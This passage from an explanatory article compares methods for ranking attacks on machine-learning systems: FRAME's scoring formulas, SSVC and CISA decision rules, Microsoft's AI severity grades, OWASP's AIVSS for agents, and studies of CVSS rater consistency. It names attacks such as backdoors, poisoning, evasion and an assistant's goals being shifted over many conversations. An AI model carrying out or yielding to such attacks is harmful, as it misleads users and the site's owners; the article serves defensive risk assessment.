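FRAME converts each answer to a number between 0 and 1, which gives much finer detail than a single rating for each objective. The owner of the shopping site can rate late reviews as a minor nuisance and a scrambled list as a disaster, although both fall under availability. The owner can also distinguish one fake review at the top of one page from a trigger phrase that works on every page.

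### The questions about feasibility

The eighteen feasibility factors are the conditions that make attacks easier or harder:

| Part of the system | What the owner is asked about |
|---|---|
| Training data | Whether the threat actor can alter the data; whether they can influence the labels; how well the company checks the data |
| Features | Whether developers define any features by hand, such as a review's length |
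| Parameters | How well the company protects them from unauthorized changes |
| Training | How often it happens; whether it starts from scratch; what feedback and system metrics the threat actor can see |
| Evaluation | Whether the company tests models on live traffic |
| Use | Whether the threat actor can alter inputs digitally; whether they can do so physically; how well the company checks inputs; what feedback and system metrics are visible |
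| Knowledge | What the threat actor knows about the training data, similar data and the model |

These answers also become numbers from 0 to 1, with higher numbers for conditions that favour the attacker more. The score for checks on the training data should therefore be high if the owner does none and low if the owner does extensive checks.

The questionnaire leaves out how many queries an attacker can send. This is a serious gap for the review model, where every query is a posted review. The three experts who assessed FRAME noticed the omission. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding a question about query volume, since monitoring systems may catch attacks that need many queries.

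Four more questions cover the type of model, its task, its data and its field of use. FRAME uses the answers to find published attacks on similar systems. The answers don't directly affect feasibility or harm.

### Rewording the questions

The general questions can be hard to apply. One is how easily the threat actor could "compromise the labeling procedure". A developer might picture someone breaking into the company's annotation software and answer "Very Hard". To prevent such misunderstandings, FRAME sends the owner's description of the system to ChatGPT, which rewords every question to suit that system. For the shopping site, the reworded question is how easily the threat actor could influence the labels, for example by saying whether a review is helpful. Any customer can do that, so the developer might now answer "Very Easy".

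Some of the reworded questions also suggest an answer. The original question about physical attacks gives the example of placing an adversarial object in front of a sensor. The reworded version adds that physical manipulation doesn't usually apply to online platforms, and that the owner may consider selecting "Not Possible". This advice is correct for the review model, but it comes from a language model that was given only a description of the system.

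The question about feedback is more doubtful. In the general version, the owner chooses between full access, scores, decisions and no feedback. In the reworded version, seeing a review's position in the list counts as decision-based feedback. A developer who thought the position revealed more would have to disagree with the question to say so. This answer removes a whole group of attacks from the ranking, as explained below.

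### The experts' table

The experts' table marks the relevant factors and harms for each attack, so the owner does not have to say which attacks a condition makes possible. Shapira and colleagues built the table from the research literature and refined it with experts in adversarial machine learning.

For instance, the experts' table assigns five of the eighteen factors to evasion with decision-only feedback: hand-made features, checks on inputs, feedback in use, digital access and physical access. It assigns eleven to a clean-label backdoor that the attacker prepares on a substitute model, including access to the training data, the checks on that data and how often the model retrains. FRAME multiplies the factors together but counts only one of digital and physical access, so the score for evasion is the product of four numbers and the score for the backdoor is the product of ten. If the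 owner scored every factor 0.8, evasion would get 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, and the backdoor 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The backdoor would look almost four times less feasible only because the experts' table assigns it more factors.

The marks for harm matter just as much. The owner answers one question about excessive resource use on all inputs and another about excessive use on certain inputs. The table marks resource-latency attacks only for the second. An owner who is very worried about a slowdown across the whole platform, but not about a few slow reviews, will therefore see a low score for these attacks. The answer about a general slowdown affects only the scores of poisoning attacks that degrade the whole model. This may be right for an attacker who can submit a few crafted reviews, but if enough slow reviews hold up the queue for everybody, FRAME fails to apply a useful answer to the attack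 that caused the delay.

### Success rates from published papers

A feasible and harmful attack might still fail most of the time, so FRAME estimates how often it would work by searching a dataset of published attacks. Each record lists the type of attack, the model and data it was tried on, and its success rate. Digital and physical attacks have separate success rates because an altered image file and a printed sticker can perform very differently.

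If some records match both the attack and the system exactly, FRAME uses only those. Otherwise it relaxes the criteria one step at a time and groups the records by how closely they match. It then takes a weighted average:

SR = (B₁w₁ + B₂w₂ + … + Bₙwₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

B is the average success rate of the records in a group, and w is the weight of that group, which is larger for closer matches. Suppose nobody has published an attack on a model quite like the review model. The closest group, attacks on other text models, has an average success rate of 0.8 and a weight of 3. A looser group, which includes image models, has a rate of 0.95 and a weight of 1. The weighted average of these invented figures is (0.8 × 3 + 0.95 × 1) / 4, or about 0.84.

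The weights let FRAME produce an estimate for almost any system, but the papers behind that estimate may match the system only very loosely, especially since more than half of the papers in the dataset concern computer vision.

### Calculating the score

FRAME first multiplies together the scores of all the feasibility factors that the table marks for an attack a, apart from digital and physical access:

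F(a) = ∏ Score(f)

It then makes two versions of the result, one for each way of carrying out the attack:

F_digital(a) = F(a) × Score(digital access)

F_physical(a) = F(a) × Score(physical access)

Multiplying treats the factors as a chain of requirements, so a single low score makes the whole attack look difficult. It also produces some very small numbers when an attack has many factors. Shapira and colleagues therefore take logarithms, which stops the few highest values from dominating, and rescale the results so that the most feasible attack gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0. For each mode m, digital or physical:

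N_m(a) = [log(F_m(a) + ε) − min_m] / (max_m − min_m)

Here min_m and max_m are the lowest and highest logarithms among all attacks in that mode. The tiny constant ε is there because zero has no logarithm.

The likelihood of success in each mode is the scaled feasibility times the published success rate:

L_m(a) = N_m(a) × SR_m(a)

The two modes combine into the chance that at least one of them works:

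L(a) = 1 − (1 − L_digital(a)) × (1 − L_physical(a))

An attack on a system that reads road signs might have a likelihood of 0.2 digitally, through altered image files, and 0.5 physically, through stickers. The combined likelihood would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. Nobody can attack the review model physically, so its combined likelihood is the same as its digital likelihood.

The formula for impact has the same shape. It uses the owner's ratings of every harm that the table marks for the attack:

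I(a) = 1 − ∏ (1 − Score(i))

An attack with one harm rated 0.5 has an impact of 0.5, and an attack with two such harms has an impact of 0.75. The equation printed in the article lacks the first "1 −", but only the version above matches the article's description of impact as rising with the number and severity of the harms.

The final score is the product of likelihood and impact, on a scale from 0 to 10:

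S(a) = min(10 × L(a) × I(a), 10)

Unlike CMLVSS, which adds its category scores, FRAME multiplies its scores together. An attack that anyone could carry out but that would do almost no damage therefore scores close to zero, whereas adding would give it points for being easy.

### Removing impossible attacks

An attack's score is zero if its impact or any of its required factors is zero. Shapira and colleagues found that this rule doesn't rule out every impossible attack. If the owner says that users see only the model's decisions, the feedback factor gets a middling value, because decisions are more useful to an attacker than nothing. FRAME would then give a positive score to an evasion attack that needs the model's numerical scores, even though no user can see them.

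Under a further rule, a score-based attack gets zero unless, in training or in use, the threat actor sees scores or has full access to the model's workings. Under another, a white-box attack gets zero unless the threat actor has complete knowledge of the model or the same full access. On the shopping site, the fake buyer's feedback counts as decision-based, so every score-based attack drops off the list, as long as the buyer sees nothing more during training.

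Unlike the rest of the method, these rules are strict. Changing the answer about feedback can add or remove a dozen attacks, whereas a slight change to the answer for most other questions moves a score only a little.

### A worked example

In this example, the owner of a shopping site wants to rank three attacks by the fake buyer. All the numbers are invented, all the attacks are digital, and the calculation leaves out ε.

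- The buyer could reword a review until it reaches the top. The two relevant factors both score 0.8, so the product is 0.64. The published success rate is 0.7, and the owner rates the harm at 0.8.
- The buyer could write reviews that slow the model down. The factors are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, which gives 0.24. The success rate is 0.9 and the harm is 0.5.
- The buyer could plant a backdoor in the training data. The factors are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, which gives 0.04, because the site filters its training data thoroughly. The success rate is 0.8, and the owner gives the harm the maximum of 1.0.

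Rewording has the highest product and the backdoor the lowest, so their scaled feasibilities are 1 and 0. The slowdown falls between them:

(log 0.24 − log 0.04) / (log 0.64 − log 0.04) = log 6 / log 16 = 0.65

The rest is multiplication:

| Attack | Scaled feasibility | Success rate | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording a review | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Slowing the model | 0.65 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
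| Planting a backdoor | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |

The backdoor gets zero because it is the least feasible of the three, even though it is possible and would do the most harm.

### Whose judgement decides the ranking

The owner can change the ranking by changing one answer. Suppose the site is about to hold a one-day sale, when late reviews would be useless, and the owner raises the harm of a slowdown from 0.5 to 1.0. The slowdown's score doubles to 5.8, which puts it ahead of rewording. The owner needs no knowledge of machine learning to make this change, and an outside expert would have no reason to make it.

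The experts can change the same attack's score almost as much without the owner noticing. Suppose the owner leaves the harm of a few slow reviews at 0.5 but has rated a slowdown across the whole platform at 0.8. In the experts' table, the second rating doesn't count towards this attack. If the experts decided to count it, the impact would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.9, and the score would rise from 2.9 to 5.2.

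A developer who disagrees with the ranking can easily reconsider a rating, but would have to study the table to find that a missing mark was responsible. The experts also have to make each choice once for all systems, and CMLVSS has the same difficulty with its weights. The experts' task is easier, though, because whether an attack needs access to the training data is mostly a technical matter, while the relative harm of tampering and delay depends on the business.

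The method's designers also decided how to turn words into numbers, how much weight to give a loose match, and whether to use logarithms. Without the logarithm, the slowdown's scaled feasibility would be 0.33 instead of 0.65, and its score 1.5 instead of 2.9.

### Using and updating the ranking

After scoring the attacks, FRAME sends the top five, with descriptions of the system and the threat actor, to ChatGPT-4o, which writes a short scenario for each. For a "Black-Box Resource-Latency Attack", for example, the owner reads about a buyer who times how long reviews take to appear. For a product that contains several models, Shapira and colleagues suggest filling in one questionnaire per model and merging the resulting lists of attacks. This assumes that a score of 6 means the same in each list, although FRAME scales feasibility separately for each model.

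FRAME also shows how to rescore a system after adding a defence. In adversarial retraining, developers train the model on examples of attacks so that it learns to resist them. The experts' table lists which attacks this helps against, and FRAME multiplies the scores of those attacks by the success rate that researchers have measured on retrained models. This counts success twice, because the original score already includes a success rate. With a rate of 0.3, the scores of the two evasion attacks on the review model fall to 1.795 and 1.678. Retraining doesn't protect against attacks that slow or copy a model, so the two slowdown attacks keep their scores and move to the top of the list.

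## Using decision rules instead of, or beside, a score

The shopping site's developers now have a slowdown at the top of their list, but they still have to decide whether to fix it this week, at the next release or never. They can't decide that from a score of 2.849 alone. To write decision rules, someone first lists the possible actions, then works out which facts about a case should lead to each one.

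### The case for rules

In *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021) argue that a ranking method should produce actions, because a team facing a flaw has to choose one. They accept that a number sometimes makes the choice obvious. For example, a parent whose child has a temperature of 40.5°C goes to the hospital. But they think security teams have neither good data nor an agreed way to measure, and numbers work best with both.

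The decimals in a score also make it look more precise than it is. CVSS's designers intended its scores to be accurate to within half a point. Critical starts at 9.0, so Spring and colleagues estimate that a flaw scored at 8.9 has about a 40% chance of actually being Critical. They estimate that analysts' errors in practice are about 1.5 to 2.5 points, which is enough that a flaw scored anywhere in the Medium band could belong in another band.

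A single score also doesn't show the value judgements behind it. The CMLVSS experts gave denial of service a weight of 0.024, but a reader who sees only a poisoning attack's score of 5.6 can't know that. With a set of rules, anyone can read each judgement, such as "if nobody has published a way to do this and the harm would be low, do nothing for now", and a manager who disagrees can point to the specific rule.

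Spring and colleagues also want teams to weigh the risk of making a change against the risk of leaving the flaw alone. Retraining the review model might make it worse at judging honest reviews, and a severity score doesn't account for that risk. Finally, they want questions about the organisation to be compulsory. CVSS makes them optional, and FOSSA, a software-security company, says most organisations don't use them.

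### SSVC's tree for organisations that run systems

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created SSVC in 2019 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. There are separate decision trees for organisations that write software, run it, or coordinate reports of flaws. The tree for those that run it, in CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment*, has four questions:

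- **Exploitation:** Are attackers using the flaw? The answer is Active if there is reliable evidence that they are, Public PoC (proof of concept) if a working exploit is public or the method is well known, and None otherwise.
- **Exposure:** Who can reach the system? Small means a local program or a tightly controlled network, Controlled means a networked service with some restrictions or protections, and Open means the internet or something like it.
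- **Automation:** Can an attacker reliably automate everything from finding a target to exploiting it?
- **Human impact:** How badly would the attack harm people's safety and the organisation's mission? The answer ranges from Low to Very High.

The answers lead to one of four actions. Defer means doing nothing for now, and Scheduled means waiting for regular maintenance. Out-of-cycle means acting sooner, with overtime if necessary. Immediate means putting everyone on the fix, even if normal operations have to stop.

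The four questions have 72 possible combinations of answers, and CERT/CC assigns an action to each. Seven lead to Defer, 42 to Scheduled, 20 to Out-of-cycle and three to Immediate. All three Immediate cases involve an openly exposed system and a flaw that attackers are already using.

CERT/CC wrote the tree for software patches, but a team can also use it when no patch exists and the team must reduce the risk some other way or accept it. This matters for machine learning because no supplier can send out a patch that stops a model from misjudging reworded text.

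### Two attacks on the review model

Suppose the fake buyer rewords a review until it reaches the top of the page. Researchers have published many ways of doing this to text models, so the method is well known and the first answer is Public PoC. Exposure is Open. Each attempt requires posting a review from a buyer's account, so the owner decides that an attacker can't reliably automate the attack.

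Assessing the harm takes more judgement. Nobody gets hurt and each misled buyer loses little money, so the harm to safety is negligible. CERT/CC's *Mission Impact* distinguishes degraded non-essential functions from an essential function that fails for longer than the organisation can accept. The owner considers trustworthy reviews essential and thinks manipulation could ruin them for weeks. This makes the human impact Medium and the action Scheduled.

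The first three answers are the same for the slowdown. Late reviews make the service worse but don't stop anything essential, so the human impact is Low. The action is again Scheduled, even though FRAME scored the two attacks at 5.984 and 2.849.

New facts can separate the two attacks:

| Attack | Exploitation | Exposure | Automatable | Human impact | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording a review | Public PoC | Open | No | Medium | Scheduled |
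| Slowing the model | Public PoC | Open | No | Low | Scheduled |
| Rewording, after the site catches sellers doing it | Active | Open | No | Medium | Out-of-cycle |
| Slowing, after the site adds a reliable time limit | Public PoC | Controlled | No | Low | Defer |

The time limit changes the exposure because it stops the model from spending too long on any one review. CERT/CC counts a protection only if it reliably interrupts the attack, which means detecting the attack reliably and quickly enough to respond. Customer complaints the next morning wouldn't qualify. If attackers could automate the attack by using a script to open accounts and post reviews, the slowdown would return to Scheduled even with the time limit.

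The question about exploitation is less useful for machine learning than for ordinary software, because nearly every attack in the research literature has a well-known method. Mansour Bahar and Wazan's language models put 47 of 56 attacks in SSVC's most urgent category. A team would get the same result from this tree only if it had evidence that real attackers were using all 47.

### Rules with deadlines

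SSVC's actions don't come with dates, but in June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a directive, BOD 26-04, that sets deadlines for US federal agencies to fix flaws. Each deadline depends on whether the public can reach the system, whether attackers are known to be using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much technical control it gives them. An agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria, and must also check whether someone has already broken in, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

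CISA analysed one large agency and found that 1% of its flaws fell under the three-day deadline, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Supporters of rules want this kind of result because it frees people to work on the few urgent cases. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be common and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

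These criteria fit software better than models. A dishonest review can reach the top of every page without giving its author any control over the site's computers, so it would never meet all four criteria. None of them concerns what the system is for, whereas SSVC's tree at least includes the question about human impact.

### Severity classes defined by outcome

Another kind of rule sorts attacks by what they achieve. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote an early guide of this kind for Microsoft's engineers, and Microsoft (2023) later announced a severity classification for AI systems, to give its engineers and outside researchers a common basis for discussing reported flaws. As it stood in November 2024, the classification included these grades:

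| Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|
| A manipulated input exposes another user's data or takes privileged actions on their behalf, without any click | Critical |
| The same, but the user has to click something | Important |
| A manipulated input only changes the model's output | Content-related issue, assessed separately |
| A poisoned model makes decisions about other users or shows them content | Critical |
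| A poisoned model affects only the attacker | Low |
| An attacker copies a model with confidential weights or architecture | Critical |
| An attacker reconstructs confidential training records | Important |
| An attacker learns whether a record was in confidential training data | Moderate |
| Denial of service | No entry |

Microsoft also considers how easy an attack is, but the table doesn't show how much that changes a grade. For leaks, the grade depends on how sensitive the data is. Reconstructing training records is Important if they are confidential, Moderate if they are for general use inside the company, and Low if they are public.

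The classification ranks the attacks on the shopping site very differently from FRAME. Rewording a review, which FRAME ranked first, gets no severity grade because it changes only the model's output. Poisoning the model is Critical because other people see the results. Copying the model, which FRAME ranked fifth, is also Critical if the model's weights are confidential. The slowdown isn't listed, and Microsoft reserves the right to grade unlisted flaws as it sees fit, so a researcher who reports a slowdown can't look up its grade in advance.

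These grades suit a company that receives reports about many products and needs to treat them alike, but they suit other owners less well. Microsoft rates membership inference as less severe than reconstruction for confidential data, whatever the data is about. For a model trained only on patients with one rare disease, where membership reveals the diagnosis, the two leaks may be almost equally harmful.

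### AIVSS: a score with a tree beside it

OWASP developed AIVSS for AI agents, which pursue goals over time and act through external tools. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8, which appears to be the latest, on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. AIVSS is based on the idea that the same software flaw does more harm in a more capable agent. A flaw that exposes a database is already harmful in a reporting tool, but an agent could read the data and email it to a competitor.

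The assessor starts with the flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score, then rates the agent on ten factors:

- how far it acts without human approval
- how powerful its tools are
- how far natural language controls its actions
- how much it relies on its surroundings to make decisions
- how unpredictable it is
- how hard it is to trace its decisions
- how long it remembers things
- whether it can take on different identities
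- how much it works with other agents
- whether it can modify itself

Each factor gets 0, 0.5 or 1. The assessor adds them up and calculates an uplift:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if nobody knows of an exploit. The final score is:

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

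The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant over a long series of conversations, so that it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1. The assistant has no relevant tools, but it has a long memory, its decisions are hard to trace, and it updates its own goals. Its factors add up to 6.5, and OWASP assumes that an exploit exists and that there is no protection:

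Uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 = 7.1

The flaw's rating has risen from Low to High. OWASP concludes that the company should restrict the assistant, for example by shortening its memory, because fixing the underlying flaw would barely change the score. This advice is useful, but it shows how little the score depends on the flaw itself. With the same factors and no protection, any flaw with a CVSS score of 1.8 or more would be rated High or Critical.

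The uplift also leaves most scores in the same band. Before the uplift, OWASP's ten worked examples have three Critical CVSS scores, three High, three Medium and one Low. After it, seven are Critical and three are High. OWASP advises against ranking scores within a band, so a team following this advice would have seven top priorities instead of three.

The mitigation factor works almost like a rule. Scores can't exceed 10 before the factor is applied, so an attack can't be rated Critical if the system has partial protection, or High or Critical if the protection is strong. OWASP describes the 0.67 as a provisional figure that its contributors agreed on, and plans to adjust it as companies report how well their protections work.

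The decision tree is a separate project that OWASP intends teams to use alongside the score. CERT/CC's *AIVSS* is a draft whose introduction is still a placeholder, but its table of 27 combinations of answers to three questions is complete. The first question is SSVC's, about exploitation. The second is whether the agent is a closely supervised "copilot", a "specialist" with autonomy in one area, or a "prime mover" that can direct other systems. The third is whether the damage would be contained, significant or critical.

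The assistant with the shifting goal probably counts as a copilot, and bad answers to one user count as contained damage. With a known exploit, the tree's action is Scheduled, which is mild for an attack with a High score. Another of OWASP's examples, an agent that shuts off a city's water after receiving false data, scores 9.2, and the tree gives Immediate if the agent counts as a prime mover. The tree separates the two cases more sharply than the scores do, largely because it includes a direct question about the damage.

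### The reply from people who prefer scores

Rules also contain weights, though not as explicit numbers. In SSVC's tree, with the other answers held fixed, changing exploitation from None to Active changes the action in 23 of 24 cases. Raising human impact from Low to Very High changes it in 15 of 18, raising exposure from Small to Open in 12 of 24, and making the attack automatable in 13 of 36. The tree therefore gives much weight to whether attackers have already started.

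That is a value judgement, and the draft tree for agents reflects a different one. It assigns Immediate to a prime mover that could do critical damage, even if nobody has found a way to exploit the flaw, whereas SSVC's tree never goes beyond Out-of-cycle without evidence of real attacks. This disagreement is easier to find by comparing two rows than by comparing two formulas, but the rows don't show which judgement is right. Spring and colleagues wrote their trees for organisations with a moderate tolerance for risk, encouraged others to change the actions, and described the trees as hypotheses that still needed testing.

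The second complaint is that rules put too many cases in the same class. More than half of the combinations in SSVC's tree lead to Scheduled, including those for both attacks on the review model. A team with time for only one fix still has to choose between them. Spring and colleagues reply that the team can fix them in any order, because CVSS's finer ranking within a class was essentially random.

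This is true of scores that are close together, but not of all scores in the same class. Suppose analysts' errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If one flaw scores 4.6 and another 4.5, the first has only about a 52% chance of being more severe. If they score 6.8 and 4.1, which are both Medium, the chance is about 90%. A score can therefore help order fixes within a class if the team ignores small differences. The shopping site's developers could use the tree to decide that both attacks can wait for regular maintenance, then use FRAME's scores to decide to work on the rewording attack first.

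Neither step would help much with the backdoor that a dishonest seller might plant before the site retrains its model on Friday. If the developers only suspect a backdoor, the exploitation answer is Public PoC. With Medium or High human impact and no automation, the action is then Scheduled, which means waiting for regular maintenance. That might be next week, when the backdoor is already in the model. The tree has no question about whether a problem will become harder to fix. A team could add one, although CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* recommends using the existing questions where possible.

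## Does agreement between owners and experts show that a ranking is right?

A team that ranks attacks, whether by score or by rule, needs a reason to trust the ranking. One common reason is that people who know the system or the attacks agree with it. Shapira and colleagues offered this kind of evidence for FRAME, using six working systems from different organisations.

### Six systems, their owners and three experts

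After the system owners filled in the questionnaire, Shapira and colleagues showed them the attacks that FRAME had ranked highest and asked whether these were the most significant risks to the system. The owners could only answer "agree" or "disagree".

Three experts in adversarial machine learning then read a description of each system and its threat actor, along with FRAME's output. They discussed each case and filled in one form together, rating from 1 to 10 how well the ranking matched real-world risk. They also gave each of the top five attacks two marks out of 10, one for accuracy (whether FRAME's score matched the attack's real severity) and one for relevance (whether the attack was a significant threat to that system).

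The table gives FRAME's highest score for each kind of attack within the top five, followed by the experts' marks. A dash means the top five contained no attack of that kind.

| System and threat actor | Integrity | Privacy | Availability | Overall accuracy | Attack accuracy | Attack relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review scoring (a buyer) | 5.984 | 2.682 | 2.849 | 9 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| Email malware filter (an outside sender) | 7.48 | 6.222 | – | 9 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
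| O-RAN traffic steering (infected devices) | 7.0 | – | 6.414 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Image ranking (a seller) | 7.48 | 2.682 | 4.694 | 8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| Satellite beam hopping (infected devices) | 7.389 | – | 6.41 | 10 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Product relevance (a seller) | 5.984 | 1.468 | 3.655 | 8 | 9.4 | 8.2 |

O-RAN is an open design for mobile networks, and the O-RAN model decides which users' traffic gets priority. The image model picks the main photograph for a product, and the relevance model orders search results. In every system except the review model, the highest availability score in the top five, where there is one, belongs to a poisoning attack that makes the model's answers worse rather than to a slowdown.

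The review model's scores follow the article's text. One of the article's charts gives slowdowns the two highest scores and labels them integrity attacks, but a later chart of the same system matches the text.

Shapira and colleagues report averages of 9 for overall accuracy, 9.2 for attack accuracy (the figures in the table average 9.3) and 8.9 for relevance. The owners of all six systems agreed with FRAME, although the image-ranking owners endorsed only the top three attacks.

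### What the agreement supports

Asking the owners about FRAME's list makes sense because they have to act on it, and they are unlikely to do so if they don't believe it. There was also no better standard available, since nobody has a record of the true severity of every attack on these six models.

FRAME multiplies many numbers together, so it could easily have produced an absurd ranking, such as one that put membership inference first for a site whose reviews are already public. Neither the owners nor the experts found an error that serious.

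The experts were also willing to be critical. They gave data reconstruction 2 out of 10 for relevance on the product-search model, while the other four attacks in that top five averaged 9.75. FRAME had also scored reconstruction low, at 1.468, so the experts could call the attack irrelevant and still call its score accurate.

### What the agreement leaves open

The owners rated the harm and then judged a list made from those ratings. Suppose the review model's developers rate wrong outputs as very harmful and slow ones as a nuisance. These ratings push integrity attacks towards the top. When the developers then say that integrity attacks are the greatest risk, they confirm that FRAME's ranking reflects their opinion. They would probably have agreed with the list even if that opinion were wrong.

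The experts saw FRAME's scores before giving their own marks, and people who have just seen a number tend to stay close to it. They also gave one joint answer, so the published figures wouldn't show it if two of them had wanted to give a 10 and the third a 6. The experts were therefore not independent of FRAME's output or of each other, although Shapira and colleagues call the result "independent agreement". The CMLVSS experts did have separate sets of weights, so Bitton and colleagues could report their agreement as a Kendall's W of 0.75.

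The relevance marks are also weak evidence about the order of the attacks. For traffic steering they averaged 10, the top of the scale, so all five attacks must have received the same mark, although FRAME had scored them from 7.0 down to 3.438. Only the accuracy marks support FRAME's order, and the experts could see FRAME's scores when they gave those marks. The experts also did not mark attacks below the top five individually, so they could have missed a serious attack ranked twelfth.

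Nobody compared FRAME with another ranking. FRAME ranked evasion with decision-only feedback first on five of the six systems, so always putting that attack first, without a questionnaire or formulas, would have matched its top choice on those five. CMLVSS also scores this attack within 0.1 points of the top. The owners might have been equally happy with another ranking.

Different methods can rank the same flaws very differently. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compares CVSS with three other ways of rating software flaws: SSVC, Microsoft's Exploitability Index, and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw. The researchers sorted the scores into classes and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between CVSS and each of the other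 methods was within 0.01 of zero. Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things, but a team that sees only one list cannot tell how different its priorities might have been with another method.

Six systems is also a very small sample. If 80% of owners accepted FRAME's list, six out of six would still accept it about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ = 0.26).

### Agreement, repeatability and accuracy

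Raters agree if different people give the same answer. A rating is repeatable if the same person gives the same answer again later, when nothing relevant has changed. It is accurate if it matches the facts. A simple model separates the three:

Rating = true severity + shared error + personal error + passing error

A shared error is a mistake that all the raters make. A personal error is one rater's lasting habit, such as always scoring privacy high. A passing error changes from day to day. All three reduce accuracy, but only personal and passing errors reduce agreement, and only passing errors reduce repeatability. Averaging answers from more raters shrinks personal and passing errors, but not shared ones.

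For example, the shopping site's developers may all believe that their filter catches planted reviews, so they all rate poisoning as difficult, and do so again a year later. If the filter doesn't work, their ratings are wrong despite being consistent and repeatable.

### How well CVSS raters agree

No one has published a test of whether FRAME's system owners would give the same answers twice, or whether two owners of the same system would agree. Researchers have studied both questions for CVSS, where hundreds of people do the same job of rating vulnerabilities from descriptions.

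Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who had used CVSS at work for an average of 6.5 years. Each person scored four of eight issues with CVSS version 3.1, working from short written descriptions. The researchers focused on three ratings that experienced users had told them were troublesome, so the results may make CVSS as a whole look worse than it is.

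| Flaw | Disputed rating | How the raters split | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious image opened in Google Chrome | Attack vector | About 70% network, 30% local | 0.33 |
| Malicious PDF opened in Adobe Acrobat | Attack vector | About 60% local, 40% network | 0.21 |
| Interception of a banking app's traffic | Attack vector | About 60% network, nearly 30% adjacent network | 0.75 |
| Malicious link to a web page | User interaction | 76% required | 0.25 |
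| Malicious code stored on a web page | User interaction | 58% required | 0.02 |
| Five of these and other flaws | Scope | About 60% unchanged, 40% changed | 0.04 to 0.08 |

Scope is whether the attack affects anything beyond the vulnerable component. Finn's coefficient compares the spread of the answers with the spread that random choices would produce. If there are two options and a share p of the raters choose one of them, it is roughly:

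1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25

With 58% on one side, this gives 1 − (0.58 × 0.42) / 0.25, or about 0.03, so the raters agreed little more than they would have by tossing coins. The published figure of 0.02 uses the exact counts. The banking app gets a much higher coefficient because the method treats the options as steps on a scale, so a split between neighbouring options such as "network" and "adjacent network" counts as a small disagreement.

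These disagreements can change a flaw's severity band. The official answers for the Acrobat flaw give a score of 7.8, which is High. A rater who chooses "network" and "changed" but keeps the other official answers gets 9.6, which is Critical.

Wunder and colleagues also asked participants what the availability rating covers. Under FIRST's guidance, it covers the performance and operation of the affected component, but not the availability of its data. Only 74 of the 196 participants chose that answer, while 112 also included the data. Two raters can therefore both mark availability as High and mean different things by it.

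Years of using CVSS had no measurable effect on how many ratings participants got right, although those who consulted the official documents while scoring did better. Around 30% of participants had never read the documents.

Organisations disagree too. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared the NVD's ratings of 44,180 flaws with those given by the companies and other bodies that publish flaws in the CVE catalogue. For 73% of these bodies, the typical flaw had at least one rating that differed from the NVD's.

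Some of these disagreements were justified. One software distributor enables by default a security feature that the original developers leave optional. This makes a flaw harder to exploit in the distributor's version, so a lower score is correct there. Two owners of the same model could disagree for equally good reasons, and forcing them to agree would make at least one ranking worse.

Zhang and colleagues also found that disagreement fell after January 2025. By a broader count, the share of bodies that typically differed from the NVD dropped from 48% to 16%. They suggest that better descriptions may have helped. However, this count assumes that the NVD agrees whenever it publishes no score of its own, so measured agreement would rise if the NVD scored fewer flaws, even if scoring became no more consistent.

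### The same rater, nine months later

Nine months after the first survey, 59 of Wunder and colleagues' participants scored two issues they had scored before and two distractors that were new to them.

| Issue | Same severity | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code stored on a web page | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Server reveals its software version | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Malicious PDF in Adobe Acrobat | 15 | 6 | 6 |
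| Missing protection on a cookie | 12 | 8 | 7 |

Sixty-eight percent of the participants changed the severity of at least one of their two issues. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed. Of these, 27 went up and 24 went down, so the participants hadn't simply become stricter. The changes look mostly like passing error, though some people may have learned something between ratings. A small change in a score near a boundary can also move it into another band.

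The participants scored alone, from short descriptions. Of these participants, 55% said that colleagues always or often review their scores at work. Such review might catch some of the inconsistency, but it might also hide it, because the agreed score doesn't show how much colleagues disagreed at first.

The Scope rating, which caused the most trouble, is not in CVSS 4.0. Wunder's university, Friedrich-Alexander-Universität, began a follow-up on that version with its *Survey on consistency of CVSSv4* (2024).

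### When raters agree closely

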